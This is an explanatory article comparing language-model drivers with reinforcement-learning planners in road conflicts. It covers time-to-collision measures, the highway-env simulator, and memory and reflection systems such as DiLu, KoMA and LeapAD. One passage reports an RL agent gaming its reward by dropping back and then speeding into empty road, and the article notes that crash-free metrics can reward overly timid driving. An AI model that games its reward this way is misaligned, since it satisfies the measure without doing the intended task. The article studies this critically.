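# Language models as drivers in road conflicts, and how they compare with reinforcement-learning planners

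## What is a conflict on the road, and how do the two kinds of planner decide in one?

A language-model driver is a driving system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses a vehicle's manoeuvres. Researchers began building such drivers in 2023. The early ones worked from written descriptions of the traffic, and later ones take in camera images. An RL planner, the older approach, is a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator with a numerical reward for each step. In the text-based designs, both kinds of planner decide, often once a second, whether to speed up, slow down, change lane or carry on, while other software locates the nearby vehicles and turns the wheel.

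That decision is rarely hard on an open road. It gets hard in what traffic engineers call a conflict, when two road users head for the same stretch of road at nearly the same time.

### Conflicts and how to time them

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model Overview* describes a conflict as a situation in which two road users will probably collide unless someone takes evasive action. An older definition, which the *TCT Manual 2018* traces to a 1977 workshop in Oslo, covers road users who come so close in space and time that they risk a collision "if their movements remain unchanged". Both definitions depend on what would happen if nobody reacted. People usually do react, so a conflict can end with only brief braking.

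In a merge, for example, the ego vehicle (the one whose decisions are under study) travels along a motorway at 25 m/s (90 km/h). A car comes off the slip road at 15 m/s and moves into its lane 30 m ahead. If both hold their speed, they collide three seconds later.

Suppose two cars approach a junction without traffic lights, one from the south and one from the west, and their paths overlap in a patch of road a few metres wide. One car clears the patch, and the other enters it 0.8 seconds later. They don't collide, but they would have if the first car had cleared the patch a second later.

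Engineers count conflicts because crashes are too rare and too random to learn from quickly. As the FHWA points out, engineers also can't use crash records to assess a junction that hasn't been built yet. Conflict counts correlate with the risk of collisions, though safety researchers still disagree about how well they predict them. The same reasoning applies to testing a planner, because several of ten crash-free drives may have come within a metre of a collision.

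The usual yardstick is time to collision (TTC), which *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at junctions, credits to Hayward in 1972. For one car behind another it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{lead}}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two vehicles, $v_{\text{ego}}$ the speed of the car behind and $v_{\text{lead}}$ the speed of the car in front. If the gap is not closing, the cars are not on course to collide, and *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) sets the value to infinity. In the merge, 30 m divided by 10 m/s gives 3 s.

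TTC does not measure how hard the driver must brake. A gap of 6 m closing at 2 m/s also gives a TTC of 3 s, but braking at 0.3 m/s² is enough to avoid contact there, while the merge requires about 1.7 m/s² (the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap). If the ego vehicle does not react for the first two seconds of the merge, 10 m remain and it must brake at 5 m/s². After 2.3 seconds it must brake at 7.1 m/s², just above the 7.06 m/s² that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) take as the dry-road limit in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*.

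Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving package, in simulation against a car turning left across its path. Of 297 runs, 102 ended in a collision even though the time to collision (TTC) at the start was between 1.85 and 3.86 s. The software braked in 79 of those 102 runs, but only after a median delay of 2.3 s from the start of the other car's turn. It never braked in the other 23.

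For crossings there is a second measure, post-encroachment time (PET), which *HERMES* credits to Cooper in 1984. It is the time between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the other arriving there:

$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{arrival of the later one}} - t_{\text{departure of the earlier one}}$$

The two cars at the junction have a post-encroachment time (PET) of 0.8 s. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that treats a PET below 1 s as a serious conflict and one above 2 s as normal interaction, so this crossing counts as serious even though the cars did not collide.

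Time to collision (TTC) is a forecast that assumes constant speed and heading, and software can recompute it at every instant. Post-encroachment time (PET) measures what the two road users actually did. Del Re, Certad and colleagues (2025) used both in *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments*, for which they sent a small robot along a fixed track through a pedestrian area in Linz. They computed PET for people who crossed in front of the robot, and took the lowest TTC during the approach for people who stopped and let it pass. Of the two measures, only TTC is available to a planner during a conflict, while PET can be used to evaluate the planner afterwards.

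Studies use different TTC thresholds for danger. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark for language models in driving, sets the threshold at 0.5 s for unsafe and 1.0 s for a near miss. Other work, including an experiment described below, treats anything under 2 s as dangerous, so counts of near misses from different papers are hard to compare.

### The simulator

Many of the experiments run in highway-env, a free simulator that Edouard Leurent created and the Farama Foundation now documents. It simulates vehicles moving along lanes, and the planner can read their positions and speeds directly from the program. The experiments therefore test the planner's decisions without testing its ability to perceive other vehicles.

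The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists ten scenarios, including a multilane motorway, a merge, a roundabout and a junction without signals. The page describes the merge as joining a motorway from a slip road, but in Leurent's project description for *highway-env*, the ego vehicle is already on the main road and has to make room for the cars coming in. A success rate for "merge" may therefore measure yielding rather than merging.

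The planner does not touch the pedals. It picks one of five meta-actions, which the Farama Foundation's *Actions* page numbers from 0 to 4: lane left, idle, lane right, faster and slower. Each one changes only a target lane or a target speed, and a low-level controller does the rest. For speed, the Farama Foundation's *Control* page gives the rule

$$a = K_p\,(v_r - v)$$

where $a$ is the acceleration, $v$ the current speed, $v_r$ the target speed and $K_p$ a fixed gain. The further the car is from its target, the harder it accelerates or brakes. A similar controller turns the distance from the target lane's centre into a heading and then into a steering angle.

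None of the five commands lets a planner brake as hard as possible in a conflict. "Slower" lowers the target speed to the next one on a fixed list, so how hard the car brakes depends on the size of that step and on $K_p$. If a planner picks an unavailable action, such as a move to the right from the rightmost lane, the simulator treats it as idle without warning. Meta-actions have nonetheless spread beyond the simulators in which they became common. *DriveMA* (2026) uses them as the language interface of a model that drives from camera images.

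Changing the number of lanes or the density of traffic can make the motorway harder. According to the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, the defaults are four lanes, a density of 1, a 40-second drive and one decision per second, with the simulator updating 15 times between decisions. The other cars follow a standard car-following formula. Success usually means getting through a fixed number of decisions without a collision. *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a language-model driver with a memory, sets the number at 30. This doesn't measure how far the car travels, so a planner that drives very slowly can score very well.

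### A language model decides

In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a language model and an RL planner the same four numbers at every step, so we can directly compare how each one decides. The numbers are the ego vehicle's speed and the TTC in the left, current and right lanes. In the earlier merge example, they might be 25 m/s, 6 s, 3 s and 1.5 s.

A small program writes these numbers into a sentence-like template, for example speed 25.0 m/s and centre lane TTC 3.0 s. This becomes part of the prompt, the text that the model receives. The rest of the prompt gives the model the role of controlling a vehicle, lists the five actions with their numbers, and adds six guidelines. The guidelines include that a TTC below 2 s is dangerous and that speeding up is allowed only if the current lane's TTC is above 3 s. A lane change is preferable if the current lane's TTC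 is below 2 s and a neighbouring lane's is above 3 s.

The merge falls between these rules, because a TTC of exactly 3.0 s is neither dangerous nor clearly safe, so the model has to decide without their help. Suppose it answers "idle". One second later the TTC is 2.0 s, which is still not below 2. A second after that it is 1.0 s, and the ego vehicle has to brake three times as hard as it would have at 3.0 s. A driver who followed the guidelines exactly could get into serious trouble, because decisions come only once a second.

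Turning traffic into text also loses precision. *ASSCG* (2026), a paper on when a driving system should consult a language model, lists weaknesses of such interfaces, including the difficulty of encoding exact continuous states in words and limited prompt length.

Anvar and colleagues asked for only the action number. Other designs have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Fu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Drive Like a Human*, print one such decision by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in highway-env. The ego vehicle is in the rightmost lane behind a slower car, and a faster car is in the lane to its left. GPT-3.5 first calls a software tool that returns the available actions. It then checks them one at a time with other tools and finds that accelerating may lead to a collision with the car ahead, holding speed is safe, and moving left is safe with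 respect to the one vehicle it would affect. It picks the lane change, explaining that the left lane gives the ego vehicle more flexibility.

In that example, the tools did much of the safety checking. The model decided what to check and chose between two options that had both passed.

A prompt can also include solved examples, which is called few-shot prompting. The model is given a few earlier traffic situations with the right decision for each, followed by the new situation, and it tends to continue the pattern without retraining. To find relevant examples, a system such as DiLu uses a second model to convert each description into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is close to the embeddings of texts with similar content. It then retrieves the stored situations whose embeddings are nearest to that of the present one.

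Finally, a decoder reads the answer. If the text ends in a 4, the decoder sends "slower" to the simulator, the target speed drops one step, and the controller brakes. A second later, the cycle starts again with new numbers.

Written instructions in the prompt influence the model's answer but do not determine it. Anvar and colleagues show a case with the ego vehicle at 22 m/s and times to collision of 1.0 s on the left, 1.0 s ahead and 4.0 s on the right. Their guidelines recommend the right lane, and they judge that a human would choose it too. Both of the small open models they tested, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, answered "slower". This single example is little evidence of how often models depart from their instructions.

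### An RL planner decides

The RL planner receives the same four numbers and no text. Anvar and colleagues describe its task as a partially observable Markov decision process ⟨X, U, T, Ω, O, R, π⟩.

- X is the set of possible states of the whole road, including everything the planner cannot observe.
- U is the set of actions, here the five meta-actions.
- T gives the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that only the present state matters for this, not the history before it.
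- Ω is the set of possible observations, here the four numbers, and O determines which observation the planner receives.
- R is the reward, a number for each state and action.
- π is the policy, the rule that turns an observation into an action.

A conflict is only partially observable to the reinforcement-learning planner, which receives the time to collision but not the gap and closing speed separately. A 30 m gap closing at 10 m/s and a 6 m gap closing at 2 m/s both appear as 3.0 s. If the ego vehicle's speed and the other lanes are also the same, the planner has to treat the two situations alike, as does the language model in this experiment.

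The reward carries everything the designers want from the driving. In most highway-env scenarios, according to the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page, it has the form

$$R = w_s\,\frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}} - w_c \cdot \text{collision}$$

where $v$ is the ego vehicle's speed, $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$ are the ends of the speed range, "collision" is 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise, and $w_s$ and $w_c$ are weights. On the default motorway the range is 20 to 30 m/s, $w_s$ is 0.4 and $w_c$ is 1, with a small bonus for keeping right. Leaving that bonus aside, a second at 25 m/s earns 0.2, a second at 20 m/s earns nothing, and a crash costs as much as five seconds at 25 m/s bring in.

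The simulator then rescales all rewards to between 0 and 1. A planner could learn to crash on purpose if rewards were negative, because a crash ends the episode and stops the penalties. When rewards are positive, a planner that crashes misses the rewards from the rest of the drive.

The reward function has no term for a safe following distance. The simulator's designers left it out deliberately because they expected a planner to learn to keep its distance, since the car ahead might brake at any time. Whether it learns this depends on how often tailgating leads to a penalty in the training traffic.

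Learning consists of estimating, for each observation $o$ and action $u$, the total reward that will follow. This estimate is called $Q(o,u)$. After every step the Q-learning rule corrects it:

$$Q(o,u) \leftarrow Q(o,u) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(o',u') - Q(o,u)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the planner just received, $o'$ is the next observation, and $u'$ runs over the actions possible there. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the difference between the value estimated after the step and the value estimated before it.

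Suppose that in the merge the planner's estimate is 20 for "faster" and 19 for "slower". It accelerates and crashes. The reward is 0 and there are no future rewards, so the bracket equals −20. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the only change is that the estimate for "faster" falls to 18, so "slower" ranks higher the next time these four numbers come up.

Speeds and times are continuous, so no table could hold every observation. A deep Q-network instead uses a neural network to compute $Q$. Anvar and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, a learning rate of 0.0001 (the step size for adjusting the network's weights) and a $\gamma$ of 0.98. With one decision per second, a reward 30 seconds away still counts for about 55% of its value. They trained for up to 50,000 steps, or about 14 hours of driving. After training, the planner computes $Q$ for each of the five actions and takes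 the action with the highest value.

### Closed loop, open loop and distribution shift

All of this describes closed-loop driving, in which each decision changes what happens next. If the ego vehicle idles in the merge, the gap in the next observation is 20 m instead of 30 m, and the planner has to decide from there. An open-loop test compares the planner's choices with a recording, usually of a human driver. If the human braked in time, the next frame shows a comfortable gap whatever the planner chose. Late braking therefore lowers the score only slightly in an open-loop test, while in a closed-loop test it can end the drive. Closed-loop results are much better evidence for conflicts, because the trouble there comes from small delays that add up.

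Even a closed-loop result holds only for the traffic in which the researchers obtained it. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tuned on and those it meets in a test. It is easy to produce in highway-env. Wen and colleagues, for instance, prepared both DiLu and an RL planner on four lanes at a density of 2, then tested them on five lanes at a density of 3. The rules of the road were the same, but the gaps were smaller and there were more cars to watch. Real roads add shifts that researchers did not anticipate when they configured the simulator.

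### Where the knowledge comes from

An RL planner starts with no knowledge of driving and learns only from reward in simulation. It learns to handle the simulated car and traffic well, but learns nothing about situations it never met there. A language model's training text contains traffic law, accident reports and a great deal about how people behave. However, the model has no practice with the vehicle it is driving, and the text doesn't specify how quickly the command "slower" takes effect.

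The case for trying language models anyway goes back to *Drive Like a Human*, which Fu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and East China Normal University published in July 2023. They argued that systems built by optimisation learn the common patterns in their data and neglect the rare ones, and that new rare cases keep appearing. Their example is a pickup truck carrying traffic cones. A conventional system may mistake the cones for roadworks and brake. Engineers can train that reaction away, but then the system may fail when cones are standing on the road. A human driver can recognise the cones as cargo by common sense. The group had an image model describe two photographs and passed the descriptions to GPT-3.5, which advised driving on when the cones were on the truck and slowing down when they were scattered on the ground. The researchers picked both photographs themselves, so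 the result illustrates their argument but doesn't test it. They also reported that GPT-3.5 passed more than 60% of its highway-env drives without any training, whereas an RL agent had learned to drop back at the start and then accelerate into the empty road, which satisfies the reward but is not how people drive. The 60% is probably due in large part to the checking tools, since DiLu, also running on GPT-3.5, completed none of its drives when it had no examples to draw on. In the paper's one conflict on a narrow road, two cars met head-on in a lane slightly wider than both together, and GPT-3.5 advised stopping to let the other pass. It advised driving on in a similar case only after a human expert had explained that there was room and the system had stored the correction.

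## How does a language-model driver learn through memory and reflection?

An RL planner learns by changing the weights of its network. A language-model driver usually runs on a model, such as GPT-3.5, that its designers don't retrain. Simulated crashes therefore leave the model unchanged, but the designers can change its prompt. Wen and colleagues built DiLu around this idea in 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. DiLu has an experience memory that stores past traffic situations and the reasoning that suited them. In a reflection step, a language model reviews a finished drive and writes corrected decisions into the memory.

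### DiLu's loop

Wen and colleagues started the memory with five situations and wrote the correct reasoning and decision for each by hand. Each entry's key is a description of the scene, and its value is the reasoning, which ends with the decision.

Once per simulated second, a program describes the road in sentences of a fixed pattern. It gives the position, speed and acceleration of the ego vehicle and of the important vehicles nearby, but nothing about what the other drivers intend or how dangerous the scene is. An OpenAI model turns the description into an embedding, and a database returns the *k* stored entries with the closest embeddings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, for which Mei, Ma and colleagues, in *Continuously Learning, Adapting, and Improving* (2024), give the formula

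$$s(e_q, e_i) = \frac{e_q \cdot e_i}{\lVert e_q \rVert\,\lVert e_i \rVert}$$

where $e_q$ is the embedding of the present scene and $e_i$ the embedding of stored entry $i$. The value is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. For the two short lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) it is 0.8.

Similar text does not guarantee similar traffic. Two of DiLu's descriptions might differ only in a gap of 30 m or 6 m and share all their other words. Mei and colleagues argue that redundant wording makes scenes hard to tell apart, so their own system cuts each description down to the type, lane and distance of the important objects before embedding it. RESPOND, another driver with a memory, avoids sentences here and matches patterns in a grid of 5 by 3 cells around the ego vehicle, according to Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop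 LLM Driving Agents?*

GPT-3.5 then receives fixed instructions, the retrieved entries, the present scene, the available actions and a driving intention, which by default is to drive safely and avoid collisions. The retrieved entries may end in different actions. In one prompt that Wen and colleagues print, two of the three end in keeping speed and one in slowing down. GPT-3.5 writes out its reasoning, followed by an action number that DiLu reads.

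If the drive ends without a crash, DiLu samples several of its decisions and stores them as they are. After a crash, GPT-4 receives the scene in which the faulty decision fell, together with GPT-3.5's reasoning. It has to explain the error, write corrected reasoning with a new decision, and suggest how to avoid the mistake in future. In outline:

```
memory = 5 hand-written cases            # scene -> reasoning, decision
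for each drive:
    log = []
    for step in 1..30:
        scene = describe(traffic)
        cases = k entries of memory most similar to scene
        reasoning, action = GPT-3.5(instructions, cases, scene)
        carry out action
        append (scene, reasoning, action) to log
        if crash: stop the drive
    if no crash:
        add a few sampled entries of log to memory
    else:
        faulty = the decision blamed for the crash
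        add GPT-4's corrected version of faulty to memory
```

Wen and colleagues give one correction in full. The ego vehicle was travelling at 19.34 m/s, and car 408 was 0.34 m ahead in the lane to its right, travelling at 17.82 m/s. GPT-3.5 classified this distance as appropriate, moved right and hit the car. GPT-4 identified the mistake as a failure to account for the cars' relative positions. It divided 0.34 m by the speed difference of 1.52 m/s to get a time to collision of 0.22 s, and replaced the lane change with slowing down.

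### What the memory experiments found

Wen and colleagues tested DiLu in highway-env, mostly on four lanes at a traffic density of 2, with one decision a second for 30 seconds and ten random seeds per setting. They counted the steps before a collision, so a finished run scores 30. Without any retrieved cases, GPT-3.5 finished no runs, and the median run lasted under 5 steps. With 40 memories, the median was 25 steps when DiLu retrieved one case per decision and 27 when it retrieved three. When it retrieved five, nearly all runs finished.

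With only ten runs, chance could have strongly affected the result. In the same paper's comparison with GRAD, an RL planner, DiLu again had 40 memories from the same kind of road but finished only 70% of its drives.

In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues separated the two kinds of entry. They started with 20 memories and added 12 sampled successes, six corrections, or both.

| Steps before a collision | Minimum | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Maximum |
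|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 initial memories | 2 | 3 | 10 | 22 | 30 |
| plus 12 successes | 3 | 7 | 24.5 | 29.3 | 30 |
| plus 6 corrections | 4 | 7.75 | 21.5 | 30 | 30 |
| plus both | 5 | 7.8 | 24.5 | 30 | 30 |

Adding six corrections to memory raised the median nearly as much as adding twelve successes, which is the paper's best evidence for reflection. But adding the corrections on top of the successes did not raise the median further. Even with both, about a quarter of the runs crashed within eight seconds. The paper did not include a comparison group with added poor-quality entries, so part of the gain may come simply from having more examples to retrieve.

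Jia and Li point out that Wen and colleagues varied the size of the memory but never swapped one set of memories for another of the same size. Jia and Li tested ten same-sized sets with their own re-implementation of DiLu on a merge, and the model did better with memory than without it for only one set.

Since the memory is text, its entries can come from outside the simulator. Wen and colleagues filled one memory with 20 cases from highway-env and another with 20 from CitySim, a dataset of vehicle trajectories from real traffic, and tested both in highway-env. The driver did better with the CitySim memory than with no memory. The CitySim memory was also more robust than the highway-env one when they moved from four lanes to five and raised the traffic density to 3. This is promising, though the test roads were still simulated. Trajectories also record only where the cars went, so the reasoning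 in the 20 CitySim entries can't have come from the recordings.

The number of retrieved cases mattered a lot. With 20 memories from the simulator, the same move to denser traffic cut the median from 13 steps to 5 when DiLu retrieved three cases, and from 30 to 23 when it retrieved five.

Fu, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *LimSim++*, tested memory on a route through a town in CARLA, a more realistic simulator with three-dimensional streets. The vehicle had 80 seconds to reach its destination without colliding or driving in the wrong lane. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 50% of drives without memory and in 100% with ten memories, of which it received three at each decision. In one failed drive without memory, it stopped well short of a junction that had no traffic lights and stayed there until time ran out.

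Those ten memories are weak evidence for self-correction, because Fu and colleagues used human expertise to correct the faulty decisions. They also appear to have taken the mistakes from earlier drives on the same route, so the test shows that good advice about known mistakes works. GPT-4 reached 90% on that route without memory.

### What later designs changed

In *KoMA*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2024) put two GPT-4 drivers into one merge, one on the main road and one on the slip road, with five ordinary simulated cars around them. Both drivers write to and read from the same memory. After 40 training drives, the pair succeeded in 14 of 20 test scenarios (70%), compared with 9 of 20 (45%) when each driver had its own memory. Success also required finishing the merge in time. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a shared memory filling up faster. If the two arrangements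 were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about one time in five.

KoMA also changed what sets off reflection. In DiLu only a crash does, while KoMA scores every decision for safety and for efficiency and looks for low scores or sudden drops. The safety score depends on the TTC after the action:

$$\text{safety} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{TTC} < 1.5\text{ s} \\ \tfrac{20}{3}\,(\text{TTC} - 1.5) & 1.5\text{ s} \le \text{TTC} \le 3\text{ s} \\ 10 & \text{TTC} > 3\text{ s} \end{cases}$$

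In the merge with a time to collision (TTC) of 3.0 s, idling for one second scores 3.3 and idling for the next second scores 0. These low scores identify both decisions as poor before any crash happens. The efficiency score compares the ego vehicle's speed with the average speed of the cars around it, so a driver that stays safe by driving very slowly also scores low.

Jiang and colleagues did not test this scoring by itself. They compared KoMA with a version they labelled DiLu, which lacked the planning steps of setting a goal and a plan before picking an action. Over 40 training drives, KoMA rose from 30% to 70%, while DiLu rose from 40% to 50%. The benefit of training also depended on the model. GPT-4 gained 40 percentage points, while GPT-3.5 and three small open models gained 15 each.

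*AGENTSCODRIVER* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) splits reflection between two roles, both played by language models. An evaluator reads the scene, the decision and the reasoning and gives a score. A reflector then uses the score to write down what was wrong, what the right decision would have been and what to learn. To isolate the effect of reflection, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five randomly chosen memories, either plain or revised through reflection, and ran ten drives with each kind. Reflection raised the mean from 9.5 to 17.5 steps per drive and the median from 5 to 14.

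This is a cleaner test of reflection than DiLu's, because both sides had the same number of memories and neither benefited from better retrieval. But it used only ten drives with one random handful of memories, so the result could be due as much to those particular memories as to reflection in general.

Hu and colleagues also report that AgentsCoDriver beat DiLu in three settings. When both retrieved five cases, for instance, AgentsCoDriver had a median of 15 steps and DiLu had 12. But it is unclear whether the two systems faced the same task, because the three rows of results for AgentsCoDriver are identical to rows that the paper gives elsewhere for a junction, one with a single controlled car and the others with two.

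All these drivers call a large model for every decision, which took DiLu 5 to 10 seconds each time. LeapAD, by Mei and colleagues, instead uses the large model to teach a small one. GPT-4 first drives in CARLA using descriptions from an image model, and the system stores its reasoning in a memory of thousands of cases, with no human labelling. Mei and colleagues then train the small model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, on those cases. The small model makes decisions about five times as fast as GPT-4 and still retrieves similar cases from the memory while driving. The system calls GPT-4 again only to analyse accidents. Unlike DiLu, LeapAD stores some of its experience in the weights of the driving model.

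The appendix to *Continuously Learning, Adapting, and Improving* (2024) reports how memory affects the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for accidents and traffic violations. The small model scored 51.77 without retrieved cases, 64.95 with one, 71.20 with two and 72.33 with three. With three cases per decision, it scored 60.72 with a memory of 90 entries, 66.68 with 900 and 72.33 with 9,000, so each tenfold increase added about six points. With 18,000 cases and about 100 corrections from the test town, LeapAD reached 83.11, slightly above the 81.31 that GPT-4 scored when driving directly.

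To test reflection, Mei and colleagues selected the routes where LeapAD had scored below 50, added GPT-4's corrections to a memory of 900 cases, and had LeapAD drive the routes again over several rounds. The average score rose, though scores on some routes fell between rounds. They attribute those drops to randomness in the simulator and the limits of the image model. The same randomness probably inflates the gain, because a route that scored badly partly through bad luck will tend to score better next time even if the driver has learnt nothing.

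### Corrections that nobody tries out

*SARAD* (2026) still uses the basic scheme. After a collision, the system gives the model the actions that led to it, has the model decide again, and adds the new strategy to its database. As in DiLu, the correction is a language model's estimate of what would have been better.

*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in language-model agents, distinguishes reflection based on the model's own knowledge from reflection based on feedback from the environment. DiLu combines the two. The simulator reports the crash, but GPT-4 alone diagnoses the mistake and proposes a better decision. DiLu then stores the diagnosis and the new decision without driving the situation again.

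The correction about car 408 shows how this can go wrong. GPT-4 was surely right to reject the lane change. But cars are several metres long, so a 0.34 m difference in position means the two were side by side, and the TTC of 0.22 s has little meaning. The more serious error concerns car 128, which was ahead of the ego vehicle in its own lane. GPT-3.5 had written that keeping the present speed could lead to a collision with this car, and GPT-4 left that claim in the corrected text. But car 128 was 50.8 m ahead and only 1.15 m/s slower, which gives a TTC of 44 s, longer than the whole drive. Keeping speed would have been safe for the moment, but the memory now holds an example answer in which a driver with 50 m of free road slows down to avoid a crash.

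Such errors may never show up in the results. After a crash, the obvious advice is to slow down, and the tests of DiLu and AgentsCoDriver count a drive as a success if it lasts 30 steps without a collision. A wrong diagnosis that makes the driver more cautious can therefore raise their success rates. The risk of missing such errors is smaller with KoMA, LimSim++ and LeapAD, because their measures also depend on finishing the merge or the route.

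It is also hard to know which decision to correct. Jiang and colleagues point out that in complex traffic, a decision made well before the last one often causes the accident. In the same merge, the ego vehicle has to brake hard once the TTC is down to 1.0 s. If "slower" doesn't brake hard enough, correcting the decision at 1.0 s to "slower" would not prevent the crash, and the entry worth storing is the one for 3.0 s. DiLu's diagram of reflection shows a drive with five decisions, the last of which is faulty.

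LeapAD gives GPT-4 more information, namely the last ten scenes before the accident, sampled once per second, with the reasoning and decision for each. In the example Mei and colleagues print, GPT-4 identified a decision two frames before the collision as the mistake. The ego vehicle was moving at 3.3 m/s with another vehicle 6.98 m ahead, and the small model chose to keep the ego vehicle's speed unchanged. GPT-4 changed this decision to a stop. Braking at 0.8 m/s² would have been enough to avoid the vehicle ahead even if it had been standing still, so the correction is probably good, provided that GPT-4 picked the right vehicle.

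A longer log doesn't help if it omits the cause of the crash. In another of LeapAD's collisions, the image model missed a car at the left rear, at the edge of the cameras' view. GPT-4 reads only the written descriptions, so to explain such a crash it would have to find fault with a decision that was reasonable given the text.

Stored successes have a similar problem. Fu and colleagues note that when a planner decides frequently, a later decision can repair an earlier mistake, so the drive's score doesn't reveal it. DiLu samples its successes from any drive that ends without a crash, so a mistake that did no harm can enter the memory as a good example. Arithmetic errors can enter the same way. In one decision that Wen and colleagues present as sound, GPT-3.5's output describes a gap of 29.55 m as larger than its preferred following distance of 30 m.

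The later designs only partly deal with this. The evaluator in AgentsCoDriver is another language model given a description of the same scene, so its evaluation is a second opinion. KoMA's safety score comes from the simulator, but it measures the action the vehicle actually took. KoMA's published algorithm stores the reflecting model's corrected action directly in the shared memory.

Reflection, where a model writes corrections, can evidently help, but it is unclear how often. Jia and Li tested their own memory system on 40 merges, and the share without a collision fell from 70% to 47.5% when they removed reflection. Only one of their ten sets of memories had done better than no memory, and they ran this test only with that one.

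A correction would not be difficult to check in a simulator. Highway-env repeats a drive exactly if it starts from the same random seed and receives the same actions, and Jia and Li used this to recover the speeds of finished drives. A designer could replay a drive up to the decision that the reflecting model identified as the mistake, substitute the corrected action, and let the driver continue to see whether the crash still happens. This is called a counterfactual rollout. Repeating it for successively earlier decisions would also show how late the driver could still have avoided the crash. The check would require more calls to the language model, because the driver has to make new decisions after every substitution. *XMind* (2026) comes closer to this kind of check by storing the outcomes of actions together with evidence from rollouts.

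## When does remembered experience help, and when does it mislead?

Suppose the ego vehicle is back in the merge, travelling at 25 m/s, with a car 30 m ahead at 15 m/s and a third car 20 m behind in the left lane. If the third car is also doing 25 m/s, the ego vehicle can move left. If the third car is doing 35 m/s, it will draw level in two seconds, and the ego vehicle should stay in its lane and brake. The descriptions of these two situations differ in one number, so a text search like DiLu's will probably return the same stored case for both, and its advice will be wrong for one of them.

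*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) measured this problem outside driving, with language-model agents that write proofs, repair programs and query databases. For example, if a query for people aged "at least 18" wrongly asks for ages greater than 18, the fix is to include 18. Applying that fix to a later request for people "strictly above 18" would be a mistake, though the two requests read almost the same. On such look-alike tasks, 27.6% of the records that agents used from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system, made the outcome worse. The share was 11.8% for CounterMem, the paper's own system, which stores each correction with the condition under which it applies. Removing the condition raised the share to 34.2%.

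Poorly matched cases lead to worse decisions because language models tend to follow the cases they receive. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) documents this tendency in several agents, including the driving agent AgentDriver, and finds that errors in stored cases carry over into later decisions. *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (2025) compared similar cases of the same risk type with randomly chosen ones, using 900 stored driving scenes and 100 test scenes. Every model tested made better decisions with the similar cases.

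Remembered experience can do more harm than good in closed-loop driving. Jia and Li tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on merges with ten sets of memories, each from eight practice drives. Without memory, the model avoided a collision in 51% of 100 merges. One set of memories raised that rate to 67%, but the other nine lowered it to between 11% and 37%. On average, memory lowered the rate by 20 percentage points.

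The practice drives seem to have changed the model's boldness more than its understanding. In another test, the car ahead taps its brakes twice and then brakes hard. GPT-4o mini crashed in every run with one set of practice drives. With another set and the same memory design, it drove so timidly that it ran out of time in every run.

Jia and Li's main results come from a small model that decided once a second. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, completed at least 90% of its merges with or without memory, though in only ten runs per method. In a small trial with 20 runs per setting, the effect of DiLu's kind of memory also depended on how often the model decided. It raised the completion rate by 40 points when the model decided every two seconds and lowered it by 30 points when the model decided three times a second.

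### More cases

One remedy is a memory so large that it nearly always holds a close match. Gan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with a planner called LetsPi in *Planning Safety Trajectories with Dual-Phase, Physics-Informed, and Transportation Knowledge-Driven Large Language Models*. Its language model sets six parameters of a social force model instead of picking a meta-action, and can also shift the vehicle's destination. The social force model, in which the destination attracts the vehicle while other vehicles and lane edges repel it, then computes a path for the next five seconds.

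LetsPi works in two phases. In the first, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters proposes settings for a recorded scene, and a program checks the resulting path. If the time to collision falls below 1.5 s or another vehicle comes within 2 m, the program returns a report and the model tries again. Safe results go into the memory. In the second phase, a smaller model receives the stored scenes most similar to the current one and chooses the settings quickly, without long reasoning. The similarity measure gives most weight to whether the vehicle is changing lane and how close its nearest neighbour is.

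The scenes came from highD, a dataset of German motorway traffic filmed by drone. Gan and colleagues counted any approach to within 2 m as a collision.

| Stored cases | Collisions | Scenes with TTC below 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.1% |
| 100 | 11.0% | 15.8% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 9.2% |
| 5,000 | 4.8% | 8.5% |
| 8,000 | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Gan and colleagues call the improvement steady, but performance was worse with 100 remembered cases than with none, probably because the closest of 100 cases is often not very similar to the current situation. Their result for an empty memory is identical to their result for a version with three fixed examples in its prompt, so the baseline may have included those examples.

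Reflection mattered as much as size. Without it, the collision rate was 8.0% instead of 3.4%. Gan and colleagues explain that the memory then filled with ordinary scenes that had been safe at the first attempt, which helped little in difficult ones. The test covered only a single five-second plan per scene, so it doesn't measure how errors build up over a closed-loop drive.

### Matching risk instead of words

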